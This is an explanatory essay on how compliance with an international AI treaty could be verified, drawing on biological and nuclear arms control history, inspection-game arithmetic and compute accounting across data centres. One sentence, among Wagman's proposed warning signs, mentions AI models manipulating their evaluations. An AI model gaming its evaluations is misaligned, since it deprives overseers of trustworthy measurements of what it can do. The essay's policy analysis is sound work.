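# Trust in the verification of an AI treaty: how governments, firms and citizens come to accept it without relying on goodwill

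## What verification has to prove, and to whom

In arms control, verification means gathering evidence about a party's conduct and judging from it whether the party complies with an agreement. Monitoring is only the evidence-gathering. For example, satellites photograph missile sites, sensors detect underground explosions, and inspectors count what they find. Rival governments have checked one another's nuclear arsenals in this way since the Cold War, and researchers now ask whether something similar could support a treaty limiting advanced artificial intelligence (AI).

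The case for verification starts from the incentive to cheat. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) trace this incentive to the fact that the benefits of a more capable system go mostly to the country that builds it, while a catastrophe would fall on everyone. A government that thinks the danger fairly small may therefore race ahead despite having signed the treaty, even if it would have preferred everybody to hold back. So Scher and Thiergart want governments to be able to check foreign and domestic developers "rather than relying on goodwill". Goodwill here means a government's readiness to keep a promise even when nobody checks and breaking it would be to the government's advantage. Some governments may well have it, but their rivals cannot observe it, and it can disappear with a change of leader.

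Verification offers confidence in place of trust. Confidence here is the belief that a violation would be detected and answered in time, and it rests on a procedure rather than on an attitude towards the other party. A shop owner who counts the till every evening doesn't need an opinion about the cashier's character. The literature on AI treaties uses the word in much this sense. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) gives the aim as "justified confidence in compliance", as opposed to trusting states to police themselves. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (2026), Shih, Song and other Chinese and Western researchers write of "greater confidence" that other countries are upholding their commitments.

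Verification still requires some trust in whoever does the checking, and detecting a violation achieves little if nobody acts on it. Scher and Thiergart concentrate on detection and leave enforcement outside their study. That is reasonable for engineers, but a government deciding whether to sign has to consider both.

### The 1972 ban on biological weapons

States have tried banning weapons without inspections. The Biological Weapons Convention, which governments began signing on 10 April 1972 and which took effect in March 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. It now has 187 member states, according to the UN disarmament office (UNODA, *About the Biological Weapons Convention*). Britain's original draft also banned research and provided for on-site verification. The United States and the Soviet Union removed both provisions when they negotiated the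 final text, according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, testimony that Leitenberg, a historian of the programme, gave to the US Congress in 2014.

The remaining provisions were weak. UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention*, a summary of the articles, lists a duty to consult over problems and a right to ask the UN Security Council to investigate a suspected breach. A United Nations (2004) background document quotes the second provision, under which a complaint should include "all possible evidence confirming its validity". The accuser had to bring evidence but had no right to enter a laboratory to collect it. The Soviet Union, as a permanent member of the council, could veto an investigation of itself.

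At the end of 1971, a few months before the Biological Weapons Convention was signed, the Soviet leadership approved a large expansion of its biological weapons programme. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities. Some belonged to the ministries of defence, agriculture and health, and others to Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation. At least seven or eight plants were ready to start producing thousands of tons of agents within a year of an order. The programme broke the treaty from the day it took force, but the West learned how the programme worked only after the director of one of its main facilities defected to Britain in 1989.

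The violation continued after it was exposed. American and British leaders and officials pressed Moscow about it as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991, and Mikhail Gorbachev, who knew about the programme, repeatedly denied that it existed. Boris Yeltsin admitted it in 1992, under American pressure, and Russia agreed that September to give outsiders access to its military biological facilities. Talks on how to do this had collapsed by 1996. Three of the military laboratories were still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg testified in 2014, and The Washington Times (2025) reported that the US government still found Russia in violation in its compliance report.

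The absence of inspection also hurt the side that kept its word. With no agreed procedure for showing that a laboratory had changed its purpose, an honest government could offer little beyond a guided tour. The United States did end its biological weapons programme, as President Nixon announced in 1969, and reporters watched the destruction of the stockpile. But Zilinskas (2016) recounts in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* that when a Soviet delegation toured former American weapons buildings in August 1972, its leader complained about the "superficiality" of the visit. Soviet weapons scientists later told Zilinskas and Leitenberg that the KGB, the Soviet security service, had briefed them all that the American programme was continuing.

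Zilinskas treats distrust of the American shutdown as an important cause of the Soviet decision, but he also thinks the heads of Soviet intelligence must have known the shutdown was genuine. The General Staff also believed that the Soviet Union lagged behind in the arms race, and an ambitious biochemist, Yuri Ovchinnikov, won funding for genetic engineering by presenting it to the party leadership as a source of weapons. Better evidence about American laboratories would not have removed either of these motives. Inspectors with a right of entry would have made dozens of Soviet sites far harder to hide, though Moscow might then have refused to sign. The convention supports the fairly narrow conclusion that a rival can learn almost nothing from a signature without checks.

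The members of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) have still not given it a way to verify compliance. An attempt to add an inspection protocol failed in 2001. Russia made the first formal complaint to the Security Council only in 2022, about American biological activities in Ukraine. The Russian International Affairs Council's *Biology is Changing, and the BWC is Falling Behind* records two votes in favour, three against and ten abstentions. Compliance and verification are still on the agenda of the working group preparing the treaty's 2027 review conference, according to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026). The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026) reported that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, reminded members again in December 2026 that the convention provides no way to verify compliance.

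### Checks inside a state and checks between rivals

Writers on AI treaties usually look to nuclear weapons for a better model, but they tend to treat two different models as one. Panda and McKeon (2026), both nuclear policy specialists, distinguish the two in their essay *Trust, but P(verify)*.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out intra-state verification, in which inspectors try to establish that civilian nuclear activity inside a country really is civilian. Their core task is to detect, in good time, the diversion of enough nuclear material to matter for a weapon. A state fails verification if it refuses the agency's safeguards or inspectors catch it violating them.

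Arms control calls for inter-state verification, in which two or more governments accept limits on their own weapons and each judges whether what it observes of the others is consistent with those limits. Deploying a prohibited missile, for example, would be a breach. Panda and McKeon stress that such verification has no standard form. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, under which Washington and Moscow scrapped a class of missiles, relied on extremely intrusive inspection, while the monitoring system of the 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests works entirely at a distance. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, uses the slogan "trust but verify" for the superpowers' arms control and "never trust, just verify" for the international inspectors of peaceful nuclear programmes.

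An AI treaty would probably need both inspections by an international agency and checks that rival states carry out themselves. Most large data centres belong to private companies and do ordinary commercial work, so checking them resembles the IAEA's job of watching civilian plants for misuse. But the countries that host the most important ones are military rivals, and neither the United States nor China is likely to leave the final verdict on the other to an agency. Commercial use also affects what inspectors may reasonably ask for, because a cloud provider, unlike a missile factory, serves customers who are not parties to the treaty.

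Panda and McKeon argue that technology has limited what governments could verify in nuclear arms control, but that the main obstacles have been political, both domestic and international. They expect the same for AI. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, gives more weight to technical obstacles, arguing that even if states could agree on rules, the difficulty of verifying compliance might make the agreement infeasible. The two views are compatible, since a government that dislikes a treaty can always point to weaknesses in the tools for verifying it.

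### What an AI treaty would count

No treaty limiting advanced AI exists as of December 2026. In November the Russian newspaper Kommersant headlined an article on the international talks *Пятилетний цикл переговоров по безопасности ИИ не принес прогресса* ("Five-year cycle of AI safety talks brought no progress", 2026). There are many proposals, and they differ a good deal in how much they would restrict.

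*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) considers a mild agreement, under which the United States and China would declare in advance any training run above a set size and let the other side monitor it. (Training is the process that produces an AI model from data.) Development would continue, and each government would only get warning. A stricter treaty could cap the size of training runs. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) describes a still stricter arrangement called Plan A, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In this scenario, the two countries pause frontier development in 2035 and restart it in 2040. During the pause, inspectors count chips, audit data centres and confine training to audited sites.

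All of these count compute, meaning the specialised chips that developers use to train and run AI models, and the calculations done on them. They count compute partly because no instrument can measure how dangerous a model will be. Nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurement. Under the INF Treaty, for instance, they used neutron readings to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) includes the objection that AI has no analogous method for detecting harmful outcomes before they appear. Chips, however, are physical objects that inspectors can count.

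They are also unusually convenient to monitor and control. Scher and Thiergart note that fewer than 20 facilities fabricate the most advanced AI chips, so inspectors could follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. Developers cannot do without these chips, and governments can deny access to them. Daley adds that data centres and their power supplies are visible from outside. The amount of compute used in training is also a sign of how capable a model is likely to be, because the most capable models tend to come from the largest training runs. The *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where both work, calls training compute a useful but imperfect proxy for capability.

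Scher and Thiergart propose ruling out a violation by accounting for nearly all the chips and showing that they were used for something else. Suppose a hypothetical data centre has 10,000 chips, which can supply 7.2 million chip-hours over 30 days. If the operator can prove that 7 million of these went on answering customers' queries, only 200,000 are unexplained, so a forbidden training run that needs 5 million cannot have taken place there.

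Twenty-five such data centres would together have 5 million unexplained chip-hours, enough for the forbidden run if a developer could spread it across all the sites, and techniques for doing that are improving. Millions of AI chips are also already in circulation, and Scher and Thiergart know of no central record of where they are. Better algorithms get more capability out of the same hardware, so some proposals would also restrict certain kinds of research, though research is much harder to count than compute. Compute remains the usual starting point because inspectors would know what to look for.

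### Three audiences

Evidence about chips would have to persuade people who want to know quite different things.

Governments want to know whether they would catch a rival in time. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust*, an Australian commentary of September 2026, argues that the major obstacle to an agreement is that a signatory unable to verify compliance has reason to assume that the others are cheating and to cheat in turn. Gan argues that mutual restraint answers the fear of falling behind only if each country can still act when the other secretly advances, which requires discovering a secret project before it succeeds. Scher and Thiergart assume that the opponent is a state prepared to spend billions of dollars on evasion, and they want the checks to slow a prohibited training run by a factor of more than a hundred, though they think weaker measures could still help in combination.

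Daley points out that verification cannot create a shared interest in restraint. If a large enough lead in AI would bring lasting dominance, the country in front has little reason to accept even a warning system, however good the sensors. His argument, like most of the technical work, applies when both sides already see something to gain.

Firms have two narrower worries, one of which is that inspections will expose their secrets. An AI company's most valuable possessions are its training methods and its models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained system, and it has good reason to suspect that an inspector may take some of this home. The Lowy Institute commentary observes that a country with frontier laboratories of its own makes a poor verifier because it could use inspections to spy on rivals, or go easy on its own companies. Cryptography may help. An article in Lawfare describes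 techniques that let a company run an agreed program on private data and prove that the result is correct without revealing the data.

The other worry is competition. A firm that honours a limit while a rival ignores it loses customers and staff for nothing, so each firm needs to know that the rules are enforced equally on everyone. This gives firms a reason to want verification as well as to fear it. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* reports that on 28 July 2026 leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Asking for tools is easier than admitting foreign inspectors, and the request does not show that the companies would admit them.

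Citizens will never see most of the evidence, so they depend on what officials and inspectors tell them. They need to decide first whether those people are honest, and then whether the treaty is worth the delayed benefits and exposure to a rival. Many Americans already want AI progress to slow. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) quotes an October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC in which 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slowly. A legislator cannot infer from these answers whether the same people would believe a report that China had kept its side of the deal.

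Satisfying one of the three audiences can make it harder to satisfy another. Daley expects domestic opponents of a treaty to use any uncertainty left by the monitoring to demand more assurance. Providing it usually requires more access, which firms and defence ministries fear.

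## Deciding how much detection is enough

Demands for more assurance can continue indefinitely, because no inspection system can rule out cheating. Secretary of State Dean Rusk told US senators at a hearing on a proposed nuclear test ban that no verification system could be completely foolproof (Senate Foreign Relations Committee, *Test Ban Negotiations and Disarmament*, 1963). A government that wants a treaty therefore has to choose a level of detection it can accept.

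One way to choose is to ask how likely detection must be to deter the other side from cheating. Mathematicians study this question with inspection games, which *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) describes as models in which an inspector checks whether somebody keeps a legal obligation that they may have an interest in breaking. The aim is to find an inspection scheme that makes compliance the better choice even for a player who plans violations carefully. The same mathematics applies to tax audits and ticket checks on trains.

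### The threshold for deterrence

The simplest version needs three quantities. G is what the inspected party gains if it cheats and nobody notices. L is its net loss if inspectors catch it, and p is the probability that they do. Compliance counts as zero. A cheater then gains G with probability 1 − p and loses L with probability p, so cheating is worth on average

(1 − p)G − pL.

Compliance pays at least as well when this comes to zero or less, which rearranges to

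p ≥ G / (G + L).

Suppose a government would gain 10 units of advantage from undetected cheating and lose 30 if it were exposed. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of detection reaches 10/40, or 25%. If the government would lose only 5, the chance of detection must reach 10/15, or about 67%. The same inspections could therefore be adequate in the first case and inadequate in the second.

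Exposure harms a violator only if other governments act on it. If they punish a detected breach with probability r, and an unpunished violator keeps its gain, then p × r, rather than p alone, has to reach the threshold. With a threshold of 0.25 and r at 0.5, inspectors need to catch half of all violations. With r at 0.2, even perfect detection falls short. The Soviet Union was close to this position with its biological weapons, since it could veto any Security Council investigation of itself. In such a case, money spent on better sensors is wasted until governments have agreed on a response.

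*The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) reaches much the same conclusion without algebra. Wagman, who once ran Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, considers perfect verification impossible and wants cheating to be detectable enough, and its consequences serious enough, that compliance makes strategic sense.

The formula is hard to use because nobody can measure G or L. A potential violator acts on its own estimates of them, which the verifying party has to guess. A government that expects a lead in AI to bring lasting dominance might put G at 1,000 rather than 10. With L still at 30, the threshold rises to 0.97, which no real inspection system is likely to reach. Two officials who agree on how well every sensor works can therefore still disagree about the treaty if they have different views of what the rival hopes to gain.

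Inspections cost money and cause friction, so a verifying party that feels sure of the other side's compliance will be tempted to skip some, which makes cheating worthwhile again. In the standard inspection game, if both sides decide afresh each time, there is no stable outcome in which the inspected party always complies. But an inspector who announces a binding inspection rate in advance can deter cheating altogether if the penalty is large enough. This is a good reason to write the number of inspections into a treaty.

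### Sampling data centres

In practice p depends heavily on how many places inspectors visit. Imagine a treaty under which governments have declared 200 data centres, of which 5 are in breach. Inspectors choose sites at random, and a visit to a guilty site always exposes it. If they visit 73, they miss the violation only when all five guilty sites happen to be among the 127 they leave out. The chance of that is

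127/200 × 126/199 × 125/198 × 124/197 × 123/196 ≈ 0.10,

so they have about a 90% chance of visiting at least one.

A single violator is much harder to find. With one guilty site among the 200, 73 visits give a 36.5% chance of reaching it, and inspectors need 180 visits to get to 90%. A 36.5% chance would deter the government that stands to lose 30 units but not the one that stands to lose 5.

Spreading a forbidden training run over many sites helps a cheater hide from an audit of chip-hours, but it also makes random visits more likely to reach a guilty site. If 25 of the 200 sites each did a share of the work, 17 visits would give a better than 90% chance of reaching at least one of them. Even then, inspectors might not recognise a small fragment of a forbidden run. If a visit to a guilty site exposes it only half the time, the original 73 visits, with five guilty sites to find, succeed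 about 64% of the time instead of 90%.

An honest site can also look guilty if an operator has lost a log or a power meter has drifted. Suppose that 1% of visits to honest sites end in a false alarm. If every site is honest, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99^73, or about 52%, over 73 visits and about 84% over 180. Governments that all keep their word should therefore expect suspicious findings in a typical year.

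The balance of true to false alarms is worse when violations are rare. With one guilty site among 200, a round of 73 visits produces on average 0.37 true alarms and 0.73 false ones, so an alarm is about twice as likely to be wrong as right. Inspectors can reduce false alarms by demanding stronger evidence, but they will then miss more real violations. A treaty therefore needs an agreed way to resolve alarms before anyone makes an accusation.

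These percentages apply only to declared sites. Random sampling can check whether declarations are accurate, but it can't show that the list is complete. Inspectors could visit all 200 declared data centres, find every one in order, and still not know about a 201st in a converted warehouse. To look for hidden sites, governments need other evidence, such as satellite images, electricity use and records of chip sales. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, argues that these unilateral methods can reveal the broad shape of a country's computing and power infrastructure but provide little reliable information about what the computers are doing.

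### The IAEA's quantities and deadlines

The IAEA has had to turn this reasoning into working rules. Its inspectors look for a "significant quantity" of nuclear material, which the IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary defines as the approximate amount from which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be excluded. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of the isotope uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The figures allow for manufacturing losses. Inspectors want to be able to conclude that nobody has diverted this much from a facility, either at once or in small amounts over an accounting period.

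The deadlines are based on conversion time, the time a state would need to turn the material into metal components for a bomb. The IAEA pessimistically assumes that the necessary plants already exist and that the state has tested its methods. The agency's 2001 glossary set the following goals for states where it had been unable to conclude that there was no undeclared nuclear material or activity.

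| Material | Conversion time | Detection goal in 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium as metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials in pure, unirradiated compounds | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched, natural or depleted uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The 2001 glossary also gives two standard detection probabilities for checks on material accounts, 90% for "high" and 20% for "low". It usually sets the chance of a false alarm at 5% or less, to limit how many discrepancies inspectors must investigate.

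Physics determines some of this, such as roughly how much plutonium a bomb needs, but other parts are choices. A state with plutonium metal could finish its bomb components in 7 to 10 days, while the goal was to detect the loss within a month. Weekly inspections would have come closer to the conversion time, but they would also have cost more and disturbed plant operators more often. In the inspection game, a 20% chance of detection deters only a state that would lose at least four times as much from exposure as it would gain from success. At 90%, a loss of one-ninth of the gain is enough.

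In its 2022 glossary, the IAEA describes targets for each state as a whole, based on the technically plausible routes to a weapon. It specifies that this analysis involves no judgement about whether the state intends to follow any of them. This rule helps to protect inspectors from accusations of bias. But somebody still has to decide what probability of detection to require on each route, which can't be derived from the physical properties of plutonium.

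### The American test of "effective" verification

American governments have used a looser standard, based on the consequences of a violation. Hafemeister, in *Presidential Report to the Congress*, quotes the definition that negotiator Paul Nitze gave during Senate hearings on the INF Treaty. If the other side broke the limits "in any militarily significant way", the United States should be able to detect it soon enough to respond and deny the violator any benefit. In 1992 Secretary of State James Baker repeated this definition for the START treaty on long-range weapons, and added that verification should reveal patterns of marginal violations that posed no immediate risk.

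Rusk had described something similar to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in 1963. He wanted verification good enough to deter the Soviet Union, and any violation that escaped detection to be too small to affect the military balance. He also wanted the United States to stay ready to resume testing in case Moscow abandoned the treaty. Krass, who studied verification for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) in the 1980s, likewise thought a workable standard had to be based on detecting militarily significant violations, since nobody could promise to detect every violation.

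The INF Treaty gives an idea of which violations are too small to matter. The United States listed six Soviet violations, and Hafemeister, who had worked on arms control for the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, judges that none mattered militarily. In one, inspectors found two SS-12 missiles at a base from which the Soviets should already have removed them. In another, Soviet officials refused for ten days in March 1990 to let Americans X-ray missiles leaving the Votkinsk factory. During the period of the six violations, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles.

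The 72 SS-23 missiles that Moscow had passed to East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria were a more awkward case. Washington learned of them only in early 1990, when East Germany announced that it was getting rid of its share. The US government called this a probable violation and accused Moscow of negotiating in bad faith, but still concluded that the treaty had strengthened Western security. That is a defensible use of Nitze's test, but it also means that American officials could tolerate the verification system's failure to find dozens of banned missiles.

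How much undetected cheating a country can tolerate depends partly on its own strength. In 2010, there was debate over New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. According to a classified State Department assessment reported by The Washington Times (2010), Russian cheating would not be significant because American nuclear forces were so large. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New START and Verification* (2011) quotes Admiral Mike Mullen, then the most senior American military officer, as saying he was "very comfortable" with the verification arrangements.

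Critics thought this standard was too low. The Heritage Foundation's *Verification and the New START Treaty* warns that a weakly verified treaty can create a false sense of security, leading a government to neglect other ways of dealing with the threat. Smith (2020), who had analysed the treaty for the Senate intelligence committee, argues in *Verification After the New START Treaty* that the INF Treaty and START are better models because their designers planned for verification from the beginning. Negotiators of an AI treaty can likewise choose limits that suit the available instruments, which may be easier than improving the instruments.

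Nitze and Baker would have disagreed about some real cases. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* quotes an assessment that Russia may have exceeded New START's limit on deployed warheads by a small number during parts of 2024. A few extra warheads would hardly have changed the balance between two arsenals of that size, so by Nitze's definition the treaty was still working. By Baker's, it would also have mattered whether Russia was exceeding the limit repeatedly.

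Politics can even affect how governments interpret instrument readings. In 1987 six American agencies split three to three over whether the Soviet Union had probably broken the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited the size of underground nuclear explosions. An explosion of a given size produces different seismic signals at the Soviet site and in Nevada, and the agencies disagreed about how much to correct for this difference in geology. Too small a correction would make lawful Soviet tests appear to exceed the limit. President Reagan broke the tie by charging Moscow with a "likely" violation. American scientists took direct measurements at the Soviet site in 1988, and President Bush withdrew the charge in 1990.

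Hafemeister, the State Department's technical lead on testing in 1987, believes the accusation helped Washington resist Mikhail Gorbachev's call for a complete test ban. He took one side in the dispute, so his account of the other side's motives deserves some caution, but the measurements did support his side on the geology. The case fits the view in SIPRI's *Technology and politics*, a chapter from Krass's study, that judging evidence of a violation is subjective and depends on the political atmosphere.

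### Three inspections or seven

The best-known argument over how much detection is enough took place in the winter of 1962–63, when the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could pick up underground explosions but could not always tell them from earthquakes, so the Americans wanted to inspect the sites of some unexplained tremors. By February 1963 they were asking for seven inspections a year, while the Soviet Union offered two or three. Daley argues that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept, and that neither came from a technical expert.

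The American number did have some connection with seismology. In *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25* (Dean, 1963), Arthur Dean, the former chief American negotiator, explains the earlier formula of one inspection for every five unidentified events. Soviet scientists had claimed there were no more than 60 such events a year in their country, which implied 12 inspections. American scientists thought there might be 100, which implied 20.

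Better data then lowered the estimates. Adrian Fisher, deputy director of the US disarmament agency, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the Soviet Union had about 170 relevant seismic events a year, and that the earlier estimate had been about two and a half times as high. When Senator Hubert Humphrey asked whether he had been right or wrong 16 months before, Fisher answered, "Wrong." Dividing the old demand for 20 inspections by two and a half gives eight, close to the seven that Washington now wanted.

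Fisher's staff had also played what he called a "peace game" with the records of an average year. They set aside those of the 170 events that were clearly not secret tests, such as tremors that were too deep underground or under the sea near the Kuril Islands. Between 30 and 40 remained suspicious. Only about 10 to 15 of these were strong enough to qualify for inspection under the previous American proposal, but the new one also covered weaker tremors. Fisher could therefore argue that seven inspections under the new rules would be harder to evade than 20 under the old.

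However, scientists could not determine how many of those 30 to 40 events needed inspecting. Suppose that the Soviet Union hid five tests among 40 suspicious events, that inspectors chose sites at random, and that they always recognised a test when they reached one. Seven inspections would have had about a 64% chance of finding at least one test, and three inspections about 34%. Three inspections were enough if a 25% chance of detection would deter Moscow, but even seven were too few if deterrence required 67%. The choice between three and seven mattered only if the chance required was between 34% and 64%, which depended on how badly Moscow wanted to test and how much it feared exposure.

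Moscow was unwilling to defend its number on technical grounds. According to Dean, Deputy Foreign Minister Vasily Kuznetsov rejected any scientific ratio between events and inspections and said that producing evidence would only prolong the discussion. A note to Kennedy's *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963) quotes Nikita Khrushchev as saying that inspection was unnecessary and that he was offering a quota only to reach agreement.

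Rusk gave the senators a reasonable explanation of this attitude. Soviet officials could learn a good deal about American testing from the press and ordinary espionage, so they didn't need to inspect the United States. Letting foreign inspectors travel around their own secretive country therefore looked to them like a one-sided concession. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman have since built a general model of this conflict, in which inspections that reassure one side also expose the other.

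Small quotas also allow fewer inspections in practice than on paper. Dean told Kuznetsov that with two or three inspections to last twelve months, the United States would effectively have only one, because it could never risk using them all up and would face a great debate at home each time it wanted to use another.

A misunderstanding made matters worse. Khrushchev believed Dean had offered to accept between two and four inspections, while Dean insisted he had mentioned only eight to ten. No interpreter had been present at Dean's conversations, according to the State Department's official summary of the diplomatic record, *Summary of Print Volume VII*. So Khrushchev may have thought he was accepting an American offer when he was making a new one, and Washington's demand for seven may have looked to him like a retreat.

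The two sides were also bargaining over the number of inspections without having agreed on what an inspection would involve. Rusk pointed out that even a hundred inspections would give no assurance if they were not properly arranged. Negotiators still had to settle who would choose which tremors to inspect, how large an area inspectors could search and who would be on the team. The Soviet Union wanted to fix the number before discussing these details, and the United States wanted to discuss the details first.

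In April, Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, wrote to Khrushchev that the gap between three and seven inspections a year "should not be impossible to resolve". They also suggested a quota covering several years in the letter, which is reproduced in the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in the Soviet* (1963). *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, a newspaper report from the same month, put the rumoured figure at 30 inspections over seven years. That was slightly more than four a year, an obvious compromise on arithmetic alone.

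By then the number of inspections had become a test of loyalty in Washington. Senator William Fulbright, who chaired the committee, complained that people were considered good patriots if they favoured more than a certain number and soft on communism if they favoured fewer. The treaty would also need automatic seismic stations, and he admitted he didn't know whether there should be 3, 10 or 100. Much of the rest of the detection system was secret, so the public had little besides these numbers by which to judge the treaty.

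In July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew his offer of two or three on-site inspections a year. The negotiators then left out underground tests and banned only tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which they could monitor from a distance. This let them conclude a treaty without ever agreeing on how much detection was enough. The Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19.

### What "in time" means for AI

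The nuclear standards depend on the amount of material needed for a bomb and the time it takes to make one. Both change slowly, but AI has no stable counterpart to either.

Harack and colleagues start from the deliberately pessimistic assumption that algorithms may improve rapidly and that developers will be able to train large models across many small sites with little loss of efficiency. A forbidden training run that takes 5 million chip-hours today might fit into the unexplained chip-hours of 25 data centres. If the requirement halved every year, the same run would take only 625,000 chip-hours in three years, and four of those data centres would be enough. A compute limit meant to prevent such runs would have to fall regularly, and governments might have to renegotiate it each time.

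Detecting violations in time is harder still. *Timely inspection and deterrence* introduces into inspection games a "critical time", the longest inspectors can take to discover a violation if the agreement is to meet its objectives. For a ban on certain training runs, the critical time ends before a banned run does, because governments need time to respond.

This changes the sampling example a great deal. Suppose that inspectors spread their 73 visits evenly over a year and that a forbidden run occupies five of the 200 data centres for 90 days. They will make about 18 visits during the run, with about a 38% chance of reaching one of the five sites. If governments need 30 days to agree on and carry out a response, only the visits in the first 60 days are useful. There are about 12 of these, and they have a 27% chance of reaching one of the sites. An inspection programme that looks 90% reliable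 over a year is then only just good enough to deter a government whose threshold is 0.25.

Late discovery also weakens the penalty. Nitze's test required the United States to deny a violator the benefit of its violation, but a government can hide copies of a finished model. If it keeps a model worth 10 units after inspectors have exposed the training run, a penalty of 30 leaves it only 20 worse off, and the probability of detection needed to deter it rises from 0.25 to 0.33. A penalty of 5 leaves it 5 units better off than if it had complied, so even certain detection would not deter it.

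Random visits are probably too slow for this job, and continuous monitoring inside data centres would suit it better. Harack and colleagues conclude that rules about computations in data centres are not verifiable today but could be after five years of serious effort, which is a long time in this field. Verification would require special hardware in the data centres and a separate facility, trusted by both sides, to check results without exposing secrets.

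Governments could also act on earlier signs of danger. Wagman proposes that they agree in advance on warning signs that would trigger a slowdown or pause, such as a rapid rise in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, more sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate their evaluations, or unusual growth in the use of chips. This would give governments more time to respond. But chip use also rises when a company wins new customers, and early signs of any kind will produce more false alarms than a finished model would. Governments would have to decide how many interruptions of honest work to accept in exchange for a few months' warning, which is the same sort of decision that Kennedy and Khrushchev failed to settle.

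American officials tolerated small nuclear violations, but that tolerance may not suit an AI treaty either. They could overlook a few dozen missiles because the United States had thousands of weapons of its own. A country that has paused its AI development has no such margin if a rival can turn a secret lead of several months into a lasting one. It could follow Rusk's advice and stay ready to restart, with chips installed and staff in place, so that late detection would do less harm. But that readiness would also let it cheat quickly, leaving its rival's inspectors even less time to notice.

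## Getting rival governments to open up

Inspectors can reach a given chance of detection only if the inspected government lets them in, and most governments have refused. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states refuse because the access a rival needs to check compliance can also help it attack. They call this the transparency-security trade-off, and use it to explain why rivals rarely agree to limit arms even though they could often save a great deal by doing so. The world's governments spent about $2.7 trillion on their militaries in 2016. The usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, is incomplete because a state could remove that fear by giving its rival enough access to check.

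### A minimum and a maximum of openness

In the model, one state (the inspected party) may build a new weapon, and another (the verifying party) may respond by attacking, imposing sanctions or building weapons itself. Any of these responses would also harm the verifying party. The two are also bargaining over some dispute, such as a border. In each round the verifying party either takes one of those actions, which ends the game, or offers a settlement. The inspected party then chooses whether to open itself to monitoring, accepts or rejects the offer, and decides in secret whether to work on the weapon. If the work succeeds, everyone learns of it at once. Until then the verifying party has some chance of detecting the work with spies and satellites, and usually a better chance if the inspected party is open.

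Without a deal, the inspected party arms, and it stays closed because openness would help its rival in a war. It has no need to hide the arming itself, since both sides expect it. In a deal, the verifying party offers a more generous settlement in return for restraint and withdraws it if it detects a violation.

Restraint then has to be worth at least as much to the inspected party as a secret attempt. If a round lasts a month, and leaving out a small discount for delay, this requires

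[q + p(1 − q)]S ≥ qG − c.

Here c is the cost of a month's secret work, q is the chance that the work completes the weapon, and p is the chance that the verifying party detects the work if it doesn't complete the weapon. G is how much better off the inspected party would be with the weapon than after exposure and punishment. S is the two sides' combined gain from a deal, and therefore the most the verifying party could offer as a reward. The left side is the expected loss of the reward, and the right side is the expected gain from a month of cheating.

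Suppose that c is 0.5, q is 5%, G is 30 and S is 5. Cheating for a month has an expected gain of 1, and p must be at least 16% to deter it. If G is 60, p must be at least 47%. Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement. If the verifying party can meet it with its own spies and satellites, the two sides can make a "closed" deal without inspections. Otherwise the other party has to allow inspections.

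Openness also has an upper limit, which they call the security requirement. If inspectors see too much, the verifying government may learn enough to gain more from attacking or starting an arms race than from keeping the deal. Suppose the inspected government can allow at most a 40% monthly chance of detection before that happens. A deal is then possible if the verifying government needs at least a 16% chance, but not if it needs 47%, because any access that satisfied it would endanger the inspected government.

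If inspections revealed nothing of military use, there would be no maximum. Coe and Vaynman prove that a deal would then always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat. They reason that perfect monitoring leaves the verifying party no worse off militarily than without a deal. The rival might still arm quickly and the verifying party might still respond slowly, but its response would start just as soon. Meanwhile, both sides would save the cost of an arms race.

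A stronger temptation to cheat calls for faster detection. If G is 120, a month of cheating brings an expected gain of 5.5, which is more than the whole reward, so even certain detection at the end of the month would not deter it. However, the model assumes short rounds. If inspectors check every week, a cheater gets only about a quarter as much done between checks, and a 27% chance of detection each week is enough to deter cheating. This works as long as the verifying party stays as ready to respond as it would have been without a deal. A government that had disbanded its own weapons programme would be less ready.

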